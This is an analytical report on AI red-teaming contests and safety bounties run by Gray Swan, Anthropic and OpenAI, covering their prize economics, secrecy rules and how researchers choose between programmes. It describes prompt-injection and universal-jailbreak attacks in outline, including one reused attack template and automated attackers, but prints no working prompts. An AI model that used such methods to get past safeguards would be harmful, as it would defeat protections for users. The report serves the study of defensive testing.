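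**Learning and enjoyment**, by contrast, increase effort. If every dollar's worth of effort also gives an entrant 50 cents' worth of skill or fun, the effort costs her half as much, and she does twice as much of it. Ten such entrants would each put in $1,800 worth of effort, or $18,000 in total, which is more than the sponsor would pay. Forbes describes one contestant, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, who began breaking models for fun. He entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or under $10 per challenge. Gray Swan and the UK institute also offered the ten people with the most breaks in 2025 a fast track to job interviews, which may have mattered more to some of them than the prize.

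### What contest results can stand in for

A sponsor can set a contest's rewards in advance. The prize fund divided by the number of successful attacks was about $2.80 in the 2025 contest and $4.60 in the second contest, excluding the cost of building the environments, running the models and judging. OpenAI's minimum payment for a safety report is $250, but the figures are not directly comparable because a bounty normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. In the 2025 contest, a break counted once for each combination of person, model and behaviour, so a hundred people could all score by breaking the same model in the same way.

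That rule suits measurement, because it shows how many people can break a model, but it is less suited to discovering new flaws. A contestant who had broken a model on one behaviour earned nothing more for finding a second, quite different way to do it, and did better by trying the first method on the next model. In the second contest, one attack template with small changes accounted for 63 of the successes that Gray Swan analysed, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Before counting, Gray Swan had removed only exact copies sent against the same model and scenario.

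The number of successful attacks can mislead a developer who wants to train a model to resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers trained copies of a small model on each collection and then tested them with new attacks. At worst, the new attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other copy in 11. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly a few tricks reworded. The test was small, and automated tools may repeat themselves more than people do, but a contest that pays per success also gives people a reason to submit the same trick many times.

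In the second contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. Because so many successes were rewordings of others, this may only show that old methods kept working on new scenarios, not that entrants still had many separate bugs left to find. The trend does confirm that nobody fixed anything during the contest. A fair comparison between models requires leaving flaws unfixed until the contest ends, whereas the purpose of a bounty is to get them fixed.

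Contests are most useful for comparing models. Bounty reports can't show whether one company's agent is safer than another's, because each company has different rules, rewards and researchers. A contest tests many models on the same scenarios, which let Gray Swan replay 2,679 successful attacks against all of them. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but no attacks that had beaten the Qwen model worked on Opus. Attacks on the strongest models are therefore especially likely to reveal flaws that affect more than one developer's models, although the set included only 44 attacks on Opus.

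Sponsors of such comparisons have an interest in the results. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic, whose models came out best, had proposed the contest. Hidden names and automatic checks make it hard to favour a sponsor during the event. The choice of scenarios could favour one more easily, even unintentionally, because a developer may suggest risks it has already worked on. Gray Swan says it pays for its new public benchmarks itself and controls what it publishes about them.

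A contest covers only the scenarios that the organiser thought of. If none involves a calendar, no entrant will find that an agent mishandles calendar invitations, though a bounty researcher could notice the flaw and report it. Even within a scenario, failure to break a model is weak evidence that it is safe. OpenAI set its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the second contest, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for people. The comparison is OpenAI's own and may overstate GPT-Red's advantage. If the human figure comes from the original contest, those people were dividing their time among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 had joined only for the last wave. Even so, GPT-5.1 evidently had weaknesses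 in many of the scenarios where people failed to break it.

Entrants also work towards whatever the judge rewards. They could see the criteria and adjust an attack until it passed, and a language model deciding whether a reply scores 7 or 8 for concealment will sometimes be wrong. In 2025 entrants could appeal if they thought the AI judges had wrongly rejected a break, but they had no reason to appeal against a verdict in their favour. Any errors that remained would therefore tend to inflate the number of successes. A bounty researcher can exaggerate too, but she has to convince an engineer who will ask how the flaw affects real customers.

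An attack that succeeds in a contest may not give that engineer much to fix. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same models, they worked again at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models, but many failed. Gray Swan had judged each attack only once during the contest because repeating hundreds of thousands of attempts would have been impractical. An attack that works less than half the time would not qualify for OpenAI's public safety bounty. When one template works across nine models, the cause probably lies in how language models follow instructions in general. Gray Swan's researchers recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. A developer could make these changes to a product's design without patching the individual attacks that won prizes.

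## Whether paid contests are replacing open programmes

Since 2024, AI developers have paid for many more contests and short bounties than before. Meanwhile, several open programmes have closed or stopped paying. A company can add a contest without ending an open programme, so these two trends alone do not show that contests are replacing open programmes. Launches and closures have to be counted separately.

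### Launches from 2023 to 2026

The table lists programmes and contests for AI flaws in the order they opened. A "one-target bounty" pays for breaking one named model or safeguard, usually by a closing date. Some require entrants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

| Opened | Organiser and target | Type | Money offered | Who could enter | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI, security flaws | Standing bounty | $200 to $20,000 per flaw | Anyone | Totals |
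| October 2023 | Google, generative AI products | Standing bounty | By severity | Anyone | A review after one year |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, an unreleased safeguard | One-target bounty | Up to $15,000 per jailbreak | Invited researchers | Yes |
| September 2024 | Gray Swan, chatbots | Contest | $40,000 | Anyone who registered | In outline |
| Late 2024 | Microsoft, a simulated email assistant | Contest | $10,000 | Registered teams | Yes, with the data |
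| February 2025 | Anthropic, an improved safeguard | Contest | $30,000, later $55,000 | Anyone | Yes |
| March 2025 | Gray Swan, 22 models | Contest | $171,800 | Adults in most countries | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, another unreleased safeguard | One-target bounty | Up to $25,000 per jailbreak | Invited researchers | No figures at closing |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | One-target bounty | $25,000 and $10,000 | Vetted researchers | Covered by NDA |
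| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | One-target bounty | $25,000 and $10,000 | Vetted researchers | Covered by NDA |
| October 2025 | Google, AI products | Standing bounty | Up to $20,000 per flaw | Anyone | In part |
| Late 2025 | Gray Swan, agents (six rounds to August 2026) | Contest | $40,000 in the first round | Adults in most countries | Yes, for the first round |
| By March 2026 | Anthropic, current safeguards | Standing private bounty | Up to $35,000 per jailbreak | Accepted applicants | Covered by NDA |
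| March 2026 | OpenAI, safety flaws | Standing bounty | Up to $7,500 per flaw | Anyone | Totals |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One-target bounty | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted researchers | Covered by NDA |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards | Standing private bounty | $50,000 | Vetted researchers | Covered by NDA |
| October 2026 | Gray Swan, deployed agents | Contest | $300,000 | Entrants who accept the conduct rules | None by early December |

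The list omits contests by smaller organisers and any unannounced private programmes, so it may exaggerate how quickly contests have spread. Still, Gray Swan alone went from offering $40,000 at its first jailbreaking championship, according to its *Latest News*, to offering over seven times as much in October 2026.

Standing programmes kept opening too. Two of the six in the table date from 2023, and the other four came later, alongside the contests.

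Most of the programmes that closed, paused or stopped paying covered ordinary software. They include the Internet Bug Bounty and the bounties at curl, Turso and Node.js. None of the organisations that ran them is known to have started a contest instead. When Anthropic closed its unpaid programme on HackerOne, it sent people to a paid bounty.

Some developers also increased their rewards. Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* reports that OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 and offered bonuses for some access-control flaws until 30 April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI raised most of the rewards below that maximum. Anthropic sponsored Gray Swan's contests while paying for software flaws and jailbreaks through its own bounties. In July 2026 it also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help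 with cyberattacks.

Contest prize funds are still small compared with what open programmes pay. Gray Swan's $300,000 fund would have covered about six weeks of rewards in Google's main bounty at its late-2024 rate.

Contests also tend to pay for things that open programmes had already excluded. Most company policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, so a jailbreaking contest usually has no open bounty to replace. Bounties and contests both pay for indirect prompt injection, however, so if contests were replacing bounties, companies might be expected to drop injections from their bounties first. In March 2026, OpenAI instead put them at the top of the list for its new safety bounty, even though Gray Swan's contest on the same subject was already recurring.

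### Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

A one-target bounty has set tasks and often a closing date, like a contest, but it pays only if somebody succeeds, like other bounties. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used this format to look for universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to find safety flaws in its released models when it announced a new bounty in August 2024. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered selected researchers early access to an unreleased safeguard, a set of classifiers that screen users' messages to Claude and its replies. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing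 power to be ready for customers.

Anthropic then let the public attack an improved version from 3 to 10 February 2025, challenging them to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It announced no prizes until the third day, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 entrants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

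Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team, did so in the last two. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised. That is about $15 per hour of work by all entrants combined. If the contest had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody got through all eight questions, so the closing date affected how safe the system looked.

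The public may seem to have done better than the invited researchers, but the numbers don't establish that. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is

e^(−3,000 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 44%

This calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a success and that the two systems were equally hard to break. But the prototype refused more requests. People in the public test also got automatic grades that would help them improve an attack, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

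In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for breaking another unreleased version of the classifiers by 18 May (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Researchers from the 2024 bounty took part, and others could apply. Four days after the new bounty closed, Anthropic moved the participants into a private programme covering Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic began with a series of short bounties, but by March 2026 it had an ongoing programme that paid up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted researchers get free access to its latest model and safeguards, and can submit a jailbreak whenever they find one. Anthropic sometimes runs short, targeted tests of unreleased classifiers within the same programme.

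### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened for applications in July 2025, after the company had released ChatGPT agent, the product it covered. It offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical risks in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Applicants described their track record and submitted a 150-word plan. Those OpenAI accepted had to sign an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

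OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes and closed applications on 15 September. It also introduced a requirement that the successful prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation system.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five and accepted attacks only on the model in the Codex desktop app. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) confirms press reports of a $25,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak, vetted entrants and an NDA. Applications ran from 23 April to 22 June, and testing from 28 April to 27 July, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026). The product, the number of questions and the moderation rule all changed between rounds, so even if OpenAI published the number of winners, it would be weak evidence of whether the company's safeguards had improved.

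Before testing on GPT-5.5 finished, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Since 27 July the programme has covered GPT-5.6, and researchers can apply at any time. OpenAI tells participating researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders may not find out which models the programme covers.

Both companies replaced bounties that had closing dates with ones that don't, which is the opposite of a shift towards contests. Neither programme is open to everyone, though. In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to open its jailbreak bounty more broadly, but apart from the one-week public test, its jailbreak bounties have stayed limited to people it selects. Participants may say they belong to the programme, but they need permission to discuss a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it.

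The stronger trend, at least for the most dangerous jailbreaks, is towards private testing. Some of this secrecy is justified because a successful attack may produce instructions for making a weapon. That reason doesn't apply to the number of participants, the hours they spent or how many succeeded, all of which Anthropic published for its first bounty without revealing the forbidden answers.

### Contests that come back

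Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest now runs regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. With the larger event in October, that makes seven in about a year. Between rounds, Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers new challenges every Wednesday on chatbots, images, agents and indirect injections.

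Contests are therefore becoming more continuous, while standing bounties are adding short campaigns. A researcher may notice little difference between a bounty with a temporary bonus and a contest that regularly opens new rounds, unless she finds a flaw that none of the contest's tasks cover.

Governments have mostly joined contests that Gray Swan was already running or planning with AI developers. According to Gray Swan (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's American counterpart, since renamed CAISI, joined the spring 2025 contest as a judge on 2 April, four days before it closed. CAISI also worked on the first injection contest. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says competitions "provide a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are".

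A contest can give a government that wants to compare developers information it can't get from one company's bounty. The government can also have its name on the published results. When Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the findings from the first injection round, their co-authors included staff from both governments' institutes.

Microsoft also ran its contest to teach more people about indirect prompt injection and give them a safe place to try it, according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025). One prize-winner, who worked on training language models, said the challenge had made him think again about their safety. Microsoft could reasonably count that as a success even if nobody had found a new kind of attack.

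### What Rethink Priorities proposed in 2023

Contests for AI flaws are at least as old an idea as bounties. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022, before it opened its first bounty. *AI Safety Bounties*, written by the research organisation Rethink Priorities between January and June 2023, uses the contest as its main example. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for its models. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI anything valuable, though some added examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and would have asked each entrant for a set of examples pointing to one specific problem.

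Rethink Priorities still thought safety bounties were worth trying, though it expected few new insights from individual reports. Bounties could produce memorable examples of AI going wrong, which might persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously, and could identify talented testers. They would also let outsiders work alongside salaried testers, who may have reasons to go easy on their employer. A trial would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of a project manager's time.

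It recommended three designs, in this order:

| Design recommended in 2023 | Closest thing that exists now | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body defines dangerous behaviour, and the public tries to produce it in available models. Ongoing, with prizes of up to $1 million | Gray Swan's contests | Separate rounds, smaller prizes, and AI developers among the sponsors |
| A developer's expert panel rewards a broad range of flaws. Public and ongoing, with prizes of up to $10,000 | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Mostly set categories, and no jailbreaks |
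| Trusted researchers test private systems for a limited time, with prizes of up to $100,000 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties | A narrower target, and no closing date any more |

The report was therefore arguing for rewards, and only its third choice had a time limit. Its first choice, in which the organiser would publish every safe submission by default, was the furthest from what companies have built. Gray Swan, by contrast, publicly released only a small fraction of the successful attacks from its first injection contest.

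Rethink Priorities estimated that ordinary bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes. Contests for AI flaws have attracted fewer participants per dollar. The two Gray Swan contests with published results each offered about $86 per entrant, and Anthropic's public test offered about $88, counting only the prizes it had announced in advance.

The report also warned that private bounties could keep examples of AI danger from the public, because people who would have explored the models anyway would be paid to keep quiet. The non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic create that risk. Rethink Priorities was unsure whether bounties would remain worthwhile as models grew more capable, and advised organisers to review each year whether public testing was still safe.

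### What a deadline buys

A closing date and a single prize make it easier to predict the cost. Suppose that 100 researchers each have an independent 2% chance of finding a different universal jailbreak, and the reward is $25,000. If the company pays only the first finder, its expected cost is

$25,000 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ $21,700

and it can't pay more than $25,000. If it pays everyone who succeeds, it should expect to pay for two jailbreaks, at a cost of $50,000, and could have to pay for many more. But paying only the first gives everyone else little reason to report a second method, which the company would also want to block. OpenAI can make smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion. Anthropic's standing programme pays for each new jailbreak, so it accepts a less predictable bill in return for hearing about more of them.

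A company can also choose a closing date that leaves time to act on the results. Anthropic used its 2024 bounty and the one in May 2025 to test safeguards before releasing them, when it could still change them without affecting customers. OpenAI's first two biology bounties covered products it had already released, so attackers might already have been able to use any jailbreak researchers found.

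Contest deadlines concentrate attention, much as the opening of a standing bounty does. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that hundreds of people had signed up for OpenAI's first bounty and found 14 flaws within 24 hours. A new contest can produce another burst of activity without a new product, and the organiser knows when to have staff ready. Anthropic kept its May 2025 bounty private partly so it could give researchers prompt feedback.

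People may lose interest between rounds. Gray Swan's Fredrikson told Kahn that the company has had to work to keep its community of about 15,000 people engaged: "If we hadn't, it definitely would be shrinking." The platform now has beginners' challenges and training certificates for periods without a major competition. These keep people in practice, but they don't test a product that a developer releases the week after a contest closes.

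A pause can also give researchers a reason to hold back a finding. Suppose someone discovers a method that would earn $1,000 from a bounty today but could probably earn $3,000 in a contest in two months. If she cares only about the money, she should wait unless the method has more than a two-thirds chance of no longer working by then. Users remain exposed while she waits. A standing bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw gives her a reason to report it immediately, if the rules cover her finding.

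## Why researchers move between programmes and platforms

When researchers test AI systems for money, their choice of company usually decides which platform they use. Bugcrowd hosts both of OpenAI's public bounties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Anthropic runs its jailbreak bounty through HackerOne, and Google handles its own reports.

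| Where findings go | Whose programmes | What researchers can submit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Google's bounties for AI products and abuse risks; OpenAI's private biology bounty | Flaws within Google's scope; universal jailbreaks at OpenAI |
| Bugcrowd | OpenAI's security and safety bounties | Security flaws, hijacked agents and other risks of abuse |
| HackerOne | Anthropic's jailbreak bounties | Universal jailbreaks, and jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks |
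| Gray Swan Arena | Contests that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored in October 2026 | Attacks on set tasks |
| 0DIN | Its own bounty, which supplies corporate customers | Jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models |

The table covers the main developers discussed so far and leaves out many smaller programmes. Companies also change hosts from time to time.

A researcher who tests ordinary software can work for dozens of companies without leaving HackerOne. But only a few companies develop frontier AI models, and someone who moves from OpenAI's public bounties to Anthropic's jailbreak bounty also has to switch from Bugcrowd to HackerOne. Economists and computer scientists have measured how people move between programmes on one platform, but there is little evidence on moves between platforms.

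### Why a new programme is worth trying

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid up to February 2016. Most programmes had a burst of finds within weeks of opening, followed by a long decline. On average, the number of finds fell in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme that pays 20 rewards in its first week pays about eight in its tenth and four a week after a year. Among the exceptions, Twitter's finds stayed almost constant, and the Russian social network VKontakte had its busiest period months after it opened.

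To explain why people leave, Maillart and colleagues calculated the expected payoff from a researcher's successive finds:

U_k = P_k × R_k

Here *k* counts the flaws that one researcher has found, P_k is the chance of getting as far as the *k*th, and R_k is the total she has earned by then. Within a single programme, they estimated that

P_k ∝ k^−1.85 and R_k ∝ k^1.40, so U_k ∝ k^−0.45

By her tenth find, a researcher has earned about 25 times as much as after her first, so later flaws pay better. But she is only about one-seventieth as likely to reach a tenth find as a first, so the expected payoff at the tenth is about 35% of that at the first.

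When they counted each researcher's finds across all 35 programmes, the chance of further finds fell much more slowly:

P_k ∝ k^−1.05 and R_k ∝ k^1.24, so U_k ∝ k^0.19

The expected payoff at the tenth find is now about 55% higher than at the first. A researcher who wants to find ten flaws therefore does better by looking in several programmes than by staying in one.

Maillart and colleagues argue that each researcher has particular skills and habits of mind, which reveal some flaws and miss others. Once a researcher has found the flaws that suit her, she makes slow progress, even if someone with different habits could still find plenty. When the number of researchers grew tenfold, the number of flaws that programmes received grew about 12.6-fold.

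The formula can't distinguish people who couldn't find a third flaw from people who got bored after two. Both groups lower P_k, so the estimates may exaggerate how quickly a programme runs out of flaws for any one person. The calculation also leaves out time spent searching, because the HackerOne data did not record it.

An invented example shows why a higher reward may not keep her. Suppose an old programme pays $3,000 for a flaw, and she has a 2% chance of finding one on any given day. A day's work there is worth

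0.02 × $3,000 = $60

A new programme pays only $1,000, but her daily chance is 10%:

0.10 × $1,000 = $100

The old programme would have to raise its reward to $5,000 to match the new one. It is also riskier for a researcher who needs the money, because in 20 working days she has a 67% chance of finding nothing there, compared with 12% at the new one.

But if she needs five unpaid days to learn how the new product works, she gives up $300 in expected earnings from the old programme. At an extra $40 a day, she needs another seven and a half days to make that up. The extra $40 will also shrink as others find the easy flaws, and it disappears once her daily chance at the new programme falls to 6%.

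Maillart and colleagues also tested whether launches drew reports away from existing programmes. For each new programme that opened in a month, existing ones received about 1.2 fewer reports each. Higher rewards at the new programmes seemed to draw away a few more, but that result was weak. The oldest programmes lost less than younger ones, perhaps because they had fewer reports left to lose. Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most. The test counted reports rather than following individual researchers, so it is indirect evidence that they moved.

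They advised companies to spend more on recruiting new people than on keeping those who had already done well. They also suggested publicising major software updates like launches, possibly with a temporary increase in rewards. OpenAI's bonus pools for new features follow the second suggestion, but its loyalty programme goes against the first.

### What researchers look for and what puts them off

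Reward records show what people did but not why. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* began with a 2019 survey that asked 56 bounty hunters to list everything that affected their work. The researchers reduced the answers to 54 factors and asked 159 hunters to rate them. They also interviewed 24 people.

The researchers converted the ratings into weights. If two factors have weights *a* and *b*, the chance that a hunter rates the first above the second is

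a ÷ (a + b)

The table gives the five highest weights in two of the survey's four groups of questions. Weights are comparable only within a column.

| What matters in choosing a programme | Weight | What makes the work hard | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.156 | Slow replies or none | 0.130 |
| Expected reward | 0.120 | Disappointing decisions on reports | 0.120 |
| Rewards set out by type of flaw | 0.117 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
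| Familiar technology | 0.113 | Poor support from the platform | 0.079 |
| Safe harbour | 0.098 | Duplicates | 0.078 |

The formula gives a hunter about a 57% chance of rating scope above reward. Many interviewees preferred a broad scope because having more places to look raises their chance of finding a flaw. One sought out programmes that paid nothing because flaws were easier to find there. These answers fit the example above, in which the lower reward was worth more because the flaw was easier to find.

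A programme's age had a weight of only 0.023, which seems to conflict with the HackerOne data. The interviews suggest that hunters use age mostly to judge other qualities of a programme. Twelve people preferred newer programmes, often because they expected more flaws to remain. Six preferred older ones, for reasons such as staff with more experience of handling reports. A hunter may therefore rate age low and still choose a new programme because she expects to find more flaws there.

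Poor communication was the main complaint. Hunters described waiting for a first reply, a severity rating or a payment, and some never got an answer. Sixteen interviewees had disagreed with a company's assessment of a flaw, usually over its severity, whether it was valid or whether someone had already reported it. Five suspected that companies sometimes tricked people to avoid paying them. Two said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope, so an unclear policy can keep a company from learning about flaws.

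A hunter can ask the platform to mediate a dispute, but the platform generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees described mediation negatively and five positively. Four thought platforms favoured the companies because the companies pay them.

The survey is better evidence of what annoys bug hunters than of why they quit. The first questionnaire asked separately about reasons for leaving, but the answers overlapped so much with general complaints that the two were merged. Most of the people who rated the factors probably came from a list of hunters with recent public reports, so those who had given up were likely to be missing. The answers also date from 2019 and 2020, before AI developers opened their bounties.

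If people who test AI models want the same things, safety bounties are at a disadvantage because their scopes are narrow, their rules can be inconsistent, and their staff have more to judge. Clearer rules and faster replies might keep some researchers from leaving, at less cost than a large increase in rewards.

### Who gets into private programmes

Not every researcher can move to the programme that would pay them best, because most programmes are private. In *Platform Openness*, Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) analysed more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. Of the programmes that never switched between private and public, 2,197 were private and 180 were public. The private ones received about half of all submissions but 59% of the unique flaws, and they paid 79% of the rewards.

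The odds that a submission described a new flaw were 1.8 times as high in private programmes as in public ones. The odds of a duplicate were 25% lower, and the odds of a rejection were 33% lower. Much of this difference probably arises because private programmes choose more experienced researchers. When researchers first submitted to a private programme, they had already found an average of 97 unique flaws and earned an average of $27,908 on Bugcrowd. For public programmes, the averages were about 11 flaws and $1,480.

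Successful researchers are scarce. Only 17.5% of the 31,754 people who had ever submitted to Bugcrowd had earned any money there. The top 100, about 0.3% of all submitters, earned 44% of the rewards, and the top ten earned nearly 14%. These top earners mostly worked in private programmes, but they sent about a fifth of their submissions to public ones.

Private programmes also attracted fewer newcomers and submissions over time. Zrahia and colleagues therefore studied 86 programmes that began as private and later opened to everyone. Compared with staying private, opening added about 23 submissions and ten new researchers a week. The extra submissions included six unique flaws and seven duplicates. If each submission costs $100 to check, the company spends almost $400 on checking for each extra unique flaw, before paying any reward.

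Most of the surge passed within three or four weeks, though activity probably stayed higher than if the programme had remained private. Programmes that waited longer before opening gained more. By the study's estimates, one that opened in its first week gained about three unique flaws a week, and one that waited a year gained about five. But a programme that waits misses whatever the wider group would have found in the meantime.

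Companies chose when to open their programmes, and some may have done so just as they released new software or began to advertise for researchers. Zrahia and colleagues found no significant difference between the programmes that opened and the others before the change, which makes the comparison more credible but can't rule out the effect of a release or advertising. They suggest starting with a private programme and opening it when activity declines. If Anthropic did this with its jailbreak bounty, then judging by the Bugcrowd figures, a wider group would probably find some jailbreaks the current group has missed, but would also send many reports that staff would have to reject.

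### What keeps people where they are

Researchers with a good record on one platform risk losing invitations to private programmes if they leave. The bug hunters in the survey gave reputation a low rating but ranked these invitations fourth among 13 platform features. Five interviewees said they needed a good reputation to keep receiving invitations, so hunters may value reputation mainly for the work it can bring. Nine interviewees said companies took people less seriously if they lacked a good reputation.

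Suppose, as another invented example, that a researcher earns $120 a day from private invitations on HackerOne. She could earn $150 a day on Bugcrowd once companies there knew her, but until then she would earn $60 a day in public programmes. If building a record takes 40 working days, she gives up $2,400 and needs another 80 days at the higher rate to recover it. Someone just starting out has no such income to give up and can choose either platform.

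The increase in AI-written reports has made a track record more valuable. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says submissions have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. Companies have responded by using researchers' track records to limit how many reports they can send, and by setting up private access tiers. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes a similar change at GitHub, which now has a public scheme and a private one. These measures protect staff from weak reports, but they make it harder for skilled researchers to start on a platform where they have no record.

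The secrecy of private jailbreak bounties also makes it harder for good testers of AI models to prove their skill elsewhere. Someone who has spent a year on such work can at best name the programme, while a software researcher can often point to published reports.

Loyalty bonuses have a smaller effect. OpenAI's top tier appears to add 15% to a reward, which would raise the $60 a day in the earlier example to $69, still well below the $100 at the new programme. A bonus of that size could sway a researcher choosing between two nearly equal programmes, but it wouldn't keep one whose chance of finding a flaw had fallen sharply.

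Researchers also stay with a programme because of what they have learned about it. One interviewee preferred a programme with modest rewards, explaining that "you actually submit more bugs because you know it better." Researchers who stay know which parts of a product have failed before and may have written their own tools for testing them. This knowledge offsets some of the decline that Maillart and colleagues measured, especially at companies that keep adding features.

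AI may be lowering this barrier. Alliancy's *L'IA industrialise la recherche de failles. Aux entreprises d'industrialiser leur réponse*, a sponsored article, claims that hunters who once spent an evening on one target now keep dozens of AI agents running across several programmes. If that is common, the researcher in the example no longer has to choose between $60 and $100 a day, because she can search both programmes for only the cost of the extra computing. The article does not include a count of people who work this way, and its sponsor has an interest in promoting bounties.

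Automation probably helps less with the search for AI safety flaws. Gray Swan requires a person to direct each agent in its contests, so entrants must still choose where to spend their time. Even in ordinary bounties, 68% of researchers in HackerOne's 2026 survey said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher rewards. Sprague expects payments for routine medium-severity flaws to fall, which would give people another reason to change programmes, even if they stayed with the same company.

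### Moves from one platform to another

Neither of the two large data sets can show whether people change platforms, because Maillart and colleagues had records only from HackerOne, and Zrahia and colleagues only from Bugcrowd. If a researcher stops reporting on HackerOne, she may have gone to Bugcrowd, taken a job or lost interest, and her HackerOne record looks the same in each case. A newcomer to Bugcrowd may have years of experience elsewhere. Similarly, the productive newcomers who appeared after Google raised its rewards may have come from other companies' programmes.

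The bug hunters' survey gives some clues about what could attract people to a platform. Hunters rated easy payment, easy reporting and the chance to read about flaws others had found as the most useful features. They liked having several ways to be paid, including cryptocurrency, and a simple way to follow a report's progress. A platform could therefore attract hunters through practical improvements, without offering larger rewards. But the survey measured how useful hunters found each feature, which doesn't show whether they would change platforms to get it.

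Some people probably use several platforms at once. A few interviewees wanted reporting forms to be more consistent across platforms, a request that makes most sense from someone who uses more than one. These people add new accounts without giving up their old ones, so a platform could lose much of a researcher's time while still counting her as a member.

Researchers who test AI models may care more about which developer they are testing than about any feature of the platform. A researcher who has found a way to hijack OpenAI's agent has to use Bugcrowd to claim the public bounty, even if she prefers HackerOne. If OpenAI moved its programme, many of the researchers who test its models would presumably follow, which gives a large developer some power over the platform it uses. A shift in activity from Bugcrowd to HackerOne might therefore show only that researchers had become more interested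 in testing models from Anthropic, which uses HackerOne.

Contests are easier to combine with other work because they last only a few weeks. An entrant can return to a bounty afterwards with her record intact, but she has to get used to different rules about what earns a reward.

### How many people can test frontier models

When Gray Swan opened its Arena in September 2024, many successful entrants needed little technical knowledge. The best performer on the original site was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at talking models into breaking their rules, according to Kahn. Some models broke within minutes, and skilled entrants could usually break even the strongest within about a day. Models have since become much harder to break, and contests now involve agents that browse websites and use tools. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says this is why the pool of capable and willing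 testers is shrinking.

Fredrikson has a commercial interest in this account. Gray Swan sells access to skilled testers, who are worth more if they are hard to find, and he was speaking on the day the company launched its redesigned site. His claim is still plausible, because the work is harder than it was in 2024. But he didn't tell Kahn how many capable testers there were then or are now.

The number he did give, about 15,000, is for participants in Gray Swan's channel on Discord, a chat service. It hasn't fallen, but people can stay in a chat channel long after they stop testing models. Far fewer people enter any one contest. Almost 2,000 entered the one in spring 2025, and 464 entered the later one on indirect prompt injection.

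That drop could reflect the decline Fredrikson describes, but the second contest's smaller prize fund could also explain it without any loss of skilled people, since prize money per entrant was about the same both times. The second contest was also shorter and narrower. Turnout for the October 2026 contest would be a better test, once Gray Swan publishes it.

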